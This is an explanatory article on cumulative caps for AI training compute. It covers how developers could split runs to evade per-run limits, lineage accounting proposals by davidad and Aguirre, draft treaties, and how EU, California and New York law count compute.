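# Cumulative caps on AI compute and capability: counting past use against later claims

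## What a cumulative cap is and why a limit on each run can be split

A cumulative cap on AI compute limits the total computing work that goes into AI development over time, so each use reduces what remains for later ones. Under a limit on each training run, the count starts again from zero with every new run. Writers on AI governance have proposed cumulative caps for the most capable general-purpose models, but they disagree about what the total should count.

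### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training an AI model means running large amounts of data through it to adjust its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output. A training run is one continuous or planned stretch of this work. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step on a chip. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares compute to the distance a car has traveled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the limit assumed in the examples below.

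Regulators care about this number because of scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate a model's training compute to its error on data it has not seen. As developers add compute, parameters and data, the error falls smoothly and predictably. Skill at practical tasks also rises, but less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that performance jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP of training compute.

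Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it, and it tracks cost closely enough that a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that many rival measures, such as a model's number of users and its demonstrated impact, are available only after release, when it may be too late.

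Compute is still a rough stand-in for capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, says that recent algorithmic progress may allow high-risk systems with less compute than previously thought. According to one set of estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the available compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, 10^26 FLOP would achieve what had taken 1.6×10^27 FLOP at the start. A limit fixed in FLOP would therefore allow more capable systems each year unless someone lowered it.

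### Thresholds and caps

A threshold is a level of compute or capability above which duties such as reporting or testing apply. A cap is a level that nobody may exceed without special permission. Both can use the same number and the same method of counting, but the accuracy of the measure matters much more for a cap. If compute overstates the danger of a harmless model, a threshold requires its developer to do some extra tests and paperwork, whereas a cap prevents the developer from building the model.

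For this reason, support for compute thresholds does not automatically extend to caps. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, but argue that it should not generally determine which safety measures a developer must finally take. They accept precautionary measures based on compute, provided that regulators can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary. A cap with a permission procedure comes close to meeting that condition. But nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, so the regulator would have to rely on evidence from smaller or earlier models.

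### How splitting defeats a limit on each run

Suppose the law forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A developer trains a model with 4×10^25 FLOP, stops, and saves the weights. A second run loads those weights and trains for another 4×10^25 FLOP, and a third run does the same with the second run's weights. Each run uses 40 percent of the limit, but the final model has received 1.2×10^26 FLOP of training, a fifth more than the law allows for a single run.

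Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this kind of evasion compute structuring, which means dividing or rearranging computing work so that regulation does not apply to it. They also discuss running the pieces in parallel at several sites and disguising training as another workload. They regard successive runs as the most straightforward and economically feasible method, because the technical details stay almost the same and only the logistics change. The developer might use a different cloud account for each piece.

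Lowering the limit does not solve the problem. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP on each run, the same developer needs a dozen runs instead of three, which is inconvenient but hardly an obstacle if saving and reloading weights is easy. In general, a developer can use up to *n* times the limit over *n* runs, and a per-run rule does not restrict *n*.

A developer can also split training across runs without having planned to. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a developer who has a model below the regulatory threshold and now wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold, but further training of the old model would, on its own, stay below it, even though the old and new compute together exceed it. Developers extend existing models for ordinary commercial reasons, so a regulator who looks at one run at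 a time cannot easily tell whether a developer is evading the threshold or saving money.

A cumulative cap removes the advantage of splitting by keeping a running total:

*remaining allowance = cap − sum of all counted past use*

If *C* is the cap and *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ are the earlier uses that count, the remaining allowance is *R* = *C* − (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ). The authority approves a new request in full only if it is no larger than *R*. The table applies a cumulative cap of 10^26 FLOP to the same three runs.

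| Request | Compute requested (FLOP) | Under a limit of 10^26 on each run | Allowance left before the run | Under a cumulative cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 4×10^25 | Allowed | 10^26 | Allowed |
| Second run | 4×10^25 | Allowed | 6×10^25 | Allowed |
| Third run | 4×10^25 | Allowed | 2×10^25 | Cut to 2×10^25, or refused |

Under a cumulative cap, a developer uses up the allowance at the same point whether it does the work in one run or thirty, provided that the authority knows about every run.

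### What the rule has to specify

The arithmetic is simple, but anyone who drafts such a rule has to make four choices that the phrase "counted past use" leaves open.

A cumulative cap needs a unit of account, meaning what the total is kept for. This could be a model, a model together with everything it was made from (its lineage), a developer, a country, or even a chip. Suppose three different companies carry out the three runs in the example and pass the weights along. Each company's total is 4×10^25 FLOP, well below the cap, but the lineage's total is 1.2×10^26, which exceeds it. If a single company instead trains three unrelated models from scratch, each lineage totals only 4×10^25 FLOP, so a lineage rule permits all three. A company-wide total blocks the third, even though it is no larger than the first. Whether blocking it is a fault or a benefit depends on whether the cap is meant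 to restrain individual models or an actor's overall pace.

The drafter must also decide which activities count. Published estimates of training compute typically cover only the final large run, known as pre-training, and leave out test runs and later refinements such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on selected data. Heim and Koessler would also count only pre-training toward thresholds, because fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of pre-training compute and many people fine-tune the same model, which would make repeated measurement impractical. They also report, however, that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A FLOP total may therefore miss much of the gain in capability even if it includes every operation. If the cap also counted inference, the computing that a finished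 model does when it answers users, a popular product could use up its owner's allowance without any new training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that inference for a widely used system can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

When a cap takes effect, someone has to decide how much past use to charge to each model or actor as an opening balance. If every balance opens at zero, a developer who already owns a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP may add a full 10^26 to it. If all past use is charged, that developer may add only 10^25, a tenth of the allowance. A rule may also have a look-back period, after which old use no longer counts. This makes record-keeping easier, but it again lets developers get around the cap by splitting a run, provided they wait long enough between the parts. Suppose use expires after a year, and the third run begins thirteen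 months after the first one ended and six months after the second. Only the second run still counts, so the remaining allowance is 6×10^25 FLOP and the third run can go ahead. The model keeps whatever it gained from the first run, even though that run's compute is no longer counted.

Finally, the rule needs a consequence for reaching the limit. The authority might refuse the request, cut it to the remaining allowance, or send it to a special procedure with stricter safety conditions. If developers only had to report reaching the limit, it would be a threshold rather than a cap. Developers can estimate a run's compute in advance, so the authority can decide before the run starts, but it still needs a rule for runs that exceed their estimates.

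### How banking law treats divided deposits

US banking law has dealt with a similar maneuver for decades. Banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government, and a customer who wants to avoid the report can split an $18,000 deposit into two of $9,000. The word "structuring" in the AI literature comes from this practice.

The law deals with splitting partly through aggregation. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. The bank must count transactions at all its domestic branches. If a customer deposits $9,000 at each of two branches on the same day and the bank knows of both deposits, it must therefore file a report, whatever the customer intended.

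Congress made structuring a separate offense in 1986. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a person who structures a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement faces up to five years in prison, or up to ten in aggravated cases. The offense is broader than the daily total because it covers cash in any amount, at any number of institutions and over any number of days, but it applies only when the purpose is evasion. The FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the body that coordinates US bank examiners, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. Examiners should not assume structuring from those deposits alone, and the bank may need to review the account's history.

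For compute, a cap on the total seems a better starting point than an offense of deliberate splitting. A developer who keeps training an old model nearly always has a respectable reason, so an offense that depended on purpose would be hard to prove, while an aggregation rule needs no such proof. The one-day window would be useless, however, because a frontier training run typically lasts about 100 days, according to Seferis and Fist. A closer model is the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) for businesses that receive cash in installments. It adds up payments over 12 months if they belong to the same transaction or to related ones. Successive runs on the same weights are related in much the same sense.

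Banking law also faces the unit-of-account problem. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers these rules, considered a customer who made same-day deposits into several accounts. It started from the principle that transactions should be added together when they are made on behalf of the same person. In another case, a customer wired cash through two agents of the same money-transfer company. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both, and the duty to report depends on what the institution knows. If several cloud companies each hosted one run of a divided project, each, like the agents, would know only about its own part, and there would be no total unless someone combined their records.

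The National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that lowers the reporting level to $1,000 for certain businesses near the Mexican border and encourages them to report transactions that look structured to stay under that amount. The Treasury apparently expects some customers to respond to the lower limit by splitting their transactions into smaller ones.

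The comparison is imperfect. The bank rules require reports but don't limit deposits, so they resemble a cumulative threshold more than a cap. Cash also adds up exactly, whereas people dispute whether 4×10^25 FLOP used on a predecessor two years ago is equivalent to 4×10^25 FLOP used today. The case for a cumulative cap depends partly on the answer.

### Existing law and the competing proposals

Current laws that count cumulative compute use the total to impose duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A provider that meets these duties may continue training. In the United States, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had set a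 reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have used the same figure. For AI, cumulative caps that forbid further use exist only as proposals.

Supporters of lineage accounting would count all the computation behind a model, including the training of earlier models that supplied its weights or generated its training data. A narrower approach, the closest to existing law, counts only the compute that one developer uses on one model, from pre-training through later refinement. Others would keep a total for each company or country, so that its past use reduces what it may request next, whichever model the compute went into. Critics of all three approaches think a running total is the wrong thing to limit, and that regulators should restrict capability, computing speed or the companies themselves.

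## Counting every computation a model descends from

The widest form of lineage accounting counts every computation whose result could have shaped a model, no matter who ran the computation or why. A narrower rule that followed only the weights would catch the developer in the earlier example, who trained one model in three successive runs, but it would miss distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer could use 9×10^25 FLOP to train a teacher, have it write out millions of worked answers, and then use another 9×10^25 FLOP to train a student on those answers, starting from random weights. The narrower rule would count only the student's own run, so the student would fit under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, even though making it took 1.8×10^26 FLOP plus the compute used to write the answers.

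Lineage accounting treats the two cases alike. Imagine every computation as a point on a chart, with an arrow to each later computation that uses its result. A computation is an ancestor of a model if the arrows lead from it to the model, and the model's total is the sum over all its ancestors, including the final run:

*L* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ

Here *c*₁ to *c*ₖ are the FLOP that each ancestor used. If a developer splits one ancestor into two pieces, the second uses the result of the first, so both are ancestors and the sum stays the same. It also stays the same if two companies run the pieces, or if they pass along data instead of weights. A developer can lower the total only by keeping some earlier result out of the model altogether, and then the model gains nothing from it. But a lineage rule does not restrain a developer's overall pace, as the earlier example of three unrelated models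 showed.

### Davidad's two thresholds

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, proposed a rule of this kind in 2023. His post *Compute Thresholds* deals with accidents during training, which he likens to a leak from a laboratory, so his controls apply before and during a run. They depend on the size of the run's "compute graph", the chart described above. Government or international inspectors must oversee any run beyond a lower limit, the Frontier threshold. They test for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed share of the run's compute budget set aside for this, and may pause the run if the model looks too dangerous for the precautions in place, though the developer can appeal. Runs beyond the higher Horizon threshold are prohibited by default, so this "threshold" is really a cap. To exceed it, a developer must convince a supermajority of an expert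 board that its safety mechanisms are adequate, and representatives of every country that is party to the rules must agree.

Davidad gives no FLOP figure for either limit, but he specifies how they should change. Both rise slightly every calendar day on a fixed schedule, because removing a limit all at once at the end of a pause could cause a sudden jump in capabilities. When someone discovers how to get more out of the same compute, a fast procedure that requires a vote of the expert board lowers both limits. The daily rise matters more here than under a limit on each run, since a lineage's total can never go down. If the Horizon threshold stood at 10^26 FLOP and rose by 0.1 percent a day (an invented rate), a lineage that had reached the limit could add 10^23 FLOP the next day. With a fixed limit, its owner would need special permission for any further training, even to repair a fault.

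The count covers all computation in the run's causal history since September 2021, in a standard unit that adjusts for number formats. Davidad names base models that the developer is fine-tuning and models that "may have been used to generate some of the training data", where "may" puts the burden of doubt on the developer. The count is also recursive. In an example from a reply under the post, run X produces a foundation model, run Y fine-tunes it, and run Z fine-tunes the result, so both X and Y count toward the limit for Z.

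Tracing every input through several years of history would be laborious, so davidad offers a safe harbor. A developer need not account for anything further if every number that enters the run is either random or part of a byte sequence that provably existed before September 2021, with those sequences joined in random order. The order probably has to be random because a developer who could arrange old words freely could reproduce the output of a 2026 model. But a developer could still have a powerful recent model pick out the most instructive tenth of the pre-2021 web and then train on that tenth. The safe harbor as worded would excuse the compute behind that selection, because every page would be old.

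### Aguirre's compute causal graph

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues for hard caps on the computation used to train AI systems and on the computation used to run them, to keep the systems from becoming too powerful or too fast. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, puts accounting first because a cap needs an agreed way to tally compute.

His method, set out in the essay's *Appendixes*, starts from a single output of a model, such as one answer. The output's "compute causal graph" consists of every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed that output. This includes generating the answer, training the model, and preparing the data. If an input came from another AI model, the graph continues into that model's history, but it stops where a human has significantly changed the input. Any earlier computation that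 could physically have affected the output counts, unless there is a clear reason to believe that it didn't.

Training Compute is the total computation in a neural network's causal graph. Output Compute is the total computation in the causal graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it. For a network that learned only from human-created data, Training Compute is the figure developers usually report. For a fine-tuned model, Aguirre counts the original model's Training Compute plus the compute used to prepare the fine-tuning data and to fine-tune the model. For a distilled model, he counts the compute used to train both the teacher and the student.

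His example of a cap allows 10^27 FLOP of Training Compute and 10^20 FLOP/s for a running system. The second limit applies to the increase in Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them. Training Compute is the same for both outputs, so it cancels, and the rate for a model that runs steadily is roughly the speed of its cluster. Companies would register runs above 10^25 FLOP in a US database. An international agency could later lower the limits to offset better algorithms, or raise them if it judged that safe.

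Davidad's rule stops tracing at a fixed date, while Aguirre's stops where a person has significantly edited the text. If a journalist drafted an article with a chatbot in 2024 and then rewrote most of it, davidad's rule would treat the chatbot as an ancestor of any model that trains on the article, whereas Aguirre's would probably stop at the rewriting. Text that a program generated in 2019 and nobody has edited since counts under Aguirre's rule but not under davidad's. A date is easier to apply, at least where a dated copy of the text exists, but the safe harbor excludes more purely human writing every year. Aguirre's cut-off avoids that problem, but somebody has to decide how much editing is significant, and writers rarely keep records of their edits.

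Aguirre also leaves out trial models that a developer discards "on the basis of human judgment". If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and an employee keeps the best one, that model's total is 10^25. If a program makes the choice, the total is 10^26, because a different result in any trial could have changed the choice. A developer could therefore keep nine-tenths of the compute out of the total by having an employee read the scores and pick the highest. Davidad makes no such exception. Aguirre's exception may matter little, since choosing the best of ten models presumably produces a less capable model than a single run ten times as long, but it gives developers a reason to have a person make every selection.

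### Adding up a lineage without counting twice

In a simple chain, where each model has one parent, it is safe to take the parent's total and add the new work. This method fails when two lines with a common ancestor meet. Developers can merge two fine-tuned models, for example by averaging their weights. Take a base model that used 10^25 FLOP and two fine-tunes of it that each added 10^24. Each fine-tune has a total of 1.1×10^25, and adding the two totals gives the merged model 2.2×10^25. But the developer trained the base only once. The correct method is to list the distinct ancestor computations and sum the list:

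10^25 + 10^24 + 10^24 = 1.2×10^25 FLOP

The merging itself costs next to nothing. (Whether the merged model gains in proportion to this total is a separate question.)

The error grows quickly with repeated merging. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the merged model in two new ways, merges the results, and repeats this until it has made four merges, including the first. Adding the parents' totals each time gives 2.2×10^25, 4.6×10^25, 9.4×10^25 and finally 1.9×10^26 FLOP, so the fourth merge appears to break a cap of 10^26. The distinct computations sum to 1.8×10^25, less than a fifth of the cap.

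A single total is therefore too little information to pass on with a model. The next developer can't tell from two totals of 1.1×10^25 whether they overlap, and so needs the whole list, with an identifier for each computation. Aguirre's definition already avoids double-counting, because it describes a set, and a set contains each member only once. His shortcut for distilled models needs care, however, because adding the student's and teacher's totals would count their base model twice if they share one.

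### The tangled lineage of DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The list must also consist of dated computations rather than model names, because two models can be each other's ancestors by name. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company built R1 on V3, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company generated V3's fine-tuning data for reasoning with "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". A program that added up parents by name would loop between V3 and R1 forever.

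The loop disappears when each name is replaced by the separate computations behind it. A computation can use only results that already exist, so a graph of computations cannot contain a loop. The table lists the main steps in an order that fits both papers. Reinforcement learning, which appears several times, is training in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones.

| Step | Computation | Earlier steps it used |
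|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training of V2.5, an older DeepSeek model | Not traced here |
| 2 | Pre-training of V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | Not traced here |
| 3 | Training of the internal R1 model | Unclear |
| 4 | Training of expert models that write fine-tuning data | 3 |
| 5 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn V3-Base into V3 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 6 | Reinforcement learning that turns V3-Base into R1-Zero | 2 |
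| 7 | Writing of starter examples for R1 | 1, 5, 6 |
| 8 | First fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for R1 | 2, 7 |
| 9 | Collection of about 800,000 training examples | 5, 8 |
| 10 | Final fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which produce R1 | 2, 5, 9 |

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, points out that step 10 starts again from V3-Base, so R1 does not inherit the weights from steps 6 and 8. Those steps contribute to R1 only through examples their models helped write, and a rule that followed weights would miss them. Such contributions can matter a lot. When DeepSeek fine-tuned V2.5 on data from the expert models in step 4, V2.5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 74.6 to 83.2 percent.

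*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's training compute at 3×10^24 FLOP and R1's at about 4×10^24. The first figure fits a common approximation of six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP. V3-Base, V3 and R1-Zero all contributed to R1, and each one's total includes this pre-training. Adding their totals would give at least 9×10^24 FLOP, most of it the same work counted three times. A complete list would also include V2.5 and the internal R1 model. The passage on V3's reasoning data does not identify the internal model's base. If the base was V3-Base, its pre-training is already on the list. If it was an older model, the older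 model's training must be added.

The DeepSeek papers also show how hard Aguirre's human cut-off would be to apply. For the starter examples in step 7, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then imitated their rewriting on further examples, and people checked the results. The annotators' rewriting might be a significant change to the input, but the checking probably is not, because it leaves correct text unchanged.

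### What two draft treaties count

A paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The binding text in Articles II and IV applies these limits to "any training run" and has no clause that adds successive runs together or counts a teacher model's compute toward its student's total. The paper's commentary on the definitions sounds cumulative, though, because it describes the limits in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI".

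The draft sets a separate limit for further training of existing models. It classes any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives the same three figures. The draft treats these models separately because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many. Governments cannot recall those weights, but they can prevent large modifications. Each run on an old model may therefore use up to one-tenth of the limit for a new model, however much compute went into the old model before. Because the limit applies to each run separately, ten runs of 9×10^22 FLOP would add 9×10^23 to the model without breaking it.

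Other provisions make this harder. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve each of those ten runs in writing. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may also use only techniques on an approved list, which could exclude distillation. Smaller runs need no approval, but the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities is equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would need about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. The draft thus relies on inspectors and the slowness of small clusters to prevent splitting, and this depends on whether governments can verify where the chips are and what they are running.

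*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, above which states ban AI systems, and a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers must follow safety regulations. Both refer to the compute "required to develop" a system, but the paper gives no rule for counting further training of an existing model. A tribunal could read the phrase as covering only the latest training run or all the compute used to develop the system, including earlier runs. The second reading seems more natural, because the limit applies to a system, not a run. Miotti would also ban the possession and use of systems above the Moratorium Threshold, so existing models above it would get no new compute allowance.

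The choice of start date matters a lot because many large models already exist. MIRI estimates that there were about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of which was OpenAI's GPT-4. If a government adopted a lineage cap today and started every count at zero, developers could use all of these models as bases or teachers without counting the models' past compute, and the models' owners would benefit most. If it counted all past use toward a limit of 10^24 FLOP, nobody could add any computation to these models. Davidad's date would count all their training since September 2021, and developers would have to reconstruct records from years when they weren't required to keep them.

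### Unknown data and popular teachers

Training data from the web is difficult for any lineage rule. People publish text written by chatbots, often without a label, and new web crawls collect it. If a single such page makes the chatbot an ancestor, a large crawl may add most of the popular models to the lineage. If the crawl contains text from all 30 models in MIRI's count, and no two of them share a pre-training run, the lineage total is at least 3×10^26 FLOP before the new model's training begins. Under a cap of 10^26, nobody could train anything on that crawl, and under Aguirre's limit of 10^27, almost a third of the allowance would already be used up.

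Davidad's safe harbor avoids the problem, but a model that trains only on old text knows nothing about events, software or science since 2021. Aguirre's cut-off helps only where people have substantially revised the text. A regulator might instead ignore any source that supplies less than, say, 1 percent of the training data. If the regulator applied that test to the data as a whole, it would disregard the data that DeepSeek used to teach R1 to reason. R1's 800,000 or so fine-tuning examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, or 0.03 percent of V3-Base's pre-training data. The test would work better if the regulator applied it to each training stage separately, since the models that wrote R1's examples supplied much of the fine-tuning data. Even then, a developer could evade it by dividing the writing among two hundred teacher models that each supplied half a percent.

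Some developers don't know where their data came from, and even when they can name the model that produced it, they may not know how much compute that model used. Davidad and Aguirre both resolve such doubts against the developer. US banks, by contrast, have to add up only the transactions they know to be related. A similar standard for lineages would reward developers who buy data without asking questions. A workable compromise might be to assume a default amount, such as the compute of the largest model on public sale when the data appeared. This would overstate the compute for many honest developers, but they could lower the figure by keeping records.

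Even with good records, a lineage cap counts a teacher model's full compute against every student trained on its answers, however small the student. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, if a company sells access to a model trained with 9.5×10^25 FLOP, a customer who trains a student on its answers has only 5×10^24 FLOP left. A student with two such teachers exceeds the cap before its own training begins. DeepSeek distilled several smaller models from R1 and released them publicly. Each inherits R1's whole lineage, about 4×10^24 FLOP or more, and would exceed a lineage cap of 10^24. So would a small program that a hospital trained to sort patient letters using a few thousand labels from a frontier model.

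A defender of the rule can answer that a student of two strong teachers might surpass both, and that a cap should prevent this. Surpassing both is plausible for a large student, depending on how much capability it gains from distillation, but hardly plausible for the hospital's program. A regulator could apply the cap only when the student's own training exceeds some minimum, perhaps 1 percent of the cap, and require only a capability test below that. The regulator would have to add up the small runs since the last test, or developers could stay below the minimum by splitting their runs again.

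## Counting what a developer spends on one model

A narrower rule would count only the compute that one developer uses for one model. The hospital's total would then include the compute used for its own program, while the frontier model's training would count toward the total of the company that paid for it.

The case for this rule is mostly practical. A company that trains a model knows how many chips it used and for how long, because it had to pay for them. It doesn't have to trace other people's work, as it would under a lineage rule. A bounded total is also easier to plan around. A developer that has used 6×10^25 FLOP under a cap of 10^26 knows that it has 4×10^25 left. Under a lineage rule, it could lose some of that allowance if someone discovered that its web data came from a chatbot.

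The drawback is that developers have a reason to move work outside the boundary, where compute isn't counted. How much they can move depends on where the boundary is drawn, and legislators and researchers have drawn it in quite different places.

### What EU law counts

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, still gives that figure. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force the same day, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that it does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The figure may change, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the European Commission's plans for the year.

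The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to work that is meant to make a model more capable before it is deployed, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pre-training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets this wording. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

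Providers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. This includes all compute that directly updates the model's parameters. A provider that starts from existing weights, or merges them into its model, must add the compute that went into those weights. Providers must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which consists of training examples written by a model. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider keeps the best ten, all 100 count, because the provider needed all of them to select the ten.

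The list of exclusions is longer. Providers may leave out tests that only diagnose a model, research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it, and auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. The compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count either, because a provider may be unable to tell that data from other public data. Most importantly for a cumulative cap, a provider that distills a student model from a teacher model need not count the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission gives no reason for this exclusion.

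A provider that distills its own model might still have the same duties for the student as for the teacher, even though the teacher's FLOP do not count toward the student's total. The Commission takes a broad view of what counts as the same model and names distillation among the techniques that make the boundary between models unclear, so it might treat the student as a later stage of the teacher.

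The Commission adds successive runs together. It treats everything a provider or its contractors do to a model after the start of its large pre-training run, including after release, as work on the same model. The developer in the opening example, with three runs of 4×10^25 FLOP, would therefore have to report 1.2×10^26 FLOP. Recital 111 mentions only compute used before deployment, so the Commission's reading goes somewhat further than the recital's text.

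The provider can calculate the total from its own records. One method that the Commission accepts multiplies four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and *U* the share of that speed the provider achieves. The guidelines list the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 as 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s. If a provider runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 percent of peak, it uses about 3.4×10^25 FLOP. The Commission wants an estimate before the large pre-training run starts and accepts an error of up to 30 percent. A provider could therefore honestly report 8×10^24 FLOP for a model that ends up using 1.04×10^25.

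Under EU law, all of a model's past training counts toward the threshold, because Article 51(2) sets no start date or look-back period. Providers whose models were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and they need not retrain a model just because information about its old data is missing. A model over the threshold is only presumed to match the most advanced models. Its provider may argue that it does not, but the provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

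### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't avoid counting a later run by calling it a fine-tune. The definition does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic data or train teacher models. Whether a company is a "frontier developer" depends on the compute that it has used or intends to use itself. If one company trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and another adds 2×10^25, the model exceeds the threshold, but arguably neither company qualifies as a frontier developer.

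The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, took a different approach to distillation. A student model counted as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. Nobody had to estimate the teacher's FLOP, and the law would not have covered the hospital's small program. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

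### The one-third test for modified models

Under the European Commission's test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modifier used more than one-third of the compute that went into the original model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

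The limit is a fraction because the compute needed to train a model on a given amount of new data grows with the model's size. With a fixed number of FLOP, a developer could modify a small model far more thoroughly than a large one.

The guidelines have no rule for adding up successive modifications, and they don't specify which version is "the original model" once several companies have worked on it. If each company compares its own work with the version it received, it can add just under one-third to the total without becoming a provider. After *n* rounds the total has grown by a factor of nearly (4/3)^*n*, or about 4.2 after five rounds. If each company instead compares its work with the first version, every round adds the same amount, and the factor is nearly 1 + *n*/3, or about 2.7 after five. A rule that added up all the rounds and compared the sum with the first version would keep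 the factor below 4/3 until someone became a provider.

The table gives the upper limit on the total, as a multiple of the first version's compute, while nobody has become a provider.

| Rounds of modification | Each compared with the latest version | Each compared with the first version | Sum compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
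| 3 | 2.37 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 4.21 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

A model can pass the systemic-risk threshold in this way without anyone having to report it. Suppose a model is trained with 6×10^24 FLOP, below the threshold of 10^25. One company adds 1.9×10^24 and another then adds 2.6×10^24, for a total of 1.05×10^25. Each addition is less than a third of the compute used for the version that company started from, so neither company is a provider, and the original provider stopped at 6×10^24. If the second company had to compare its addition with the original model's compute, the figure would be 43 percent. It would then be a provider and would have to count the compute used to train the weights it started from, which would put it over the threshold.

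One-third is only an indication, and the Commission could treat five rounds by one company as a single modification. That seems the natural reading if the question is whether the company has changed the model significantly. Five rounds by five unconnected companies are harder to deal with, because no single company has changed the model much. A running count, starting from the last version that had a provider, could be passed along with the weights, and the duties could go to whichever company pushes the count above one-third. The problem is largely theoretical for now, since the Commission says that few modifications reach one-third.

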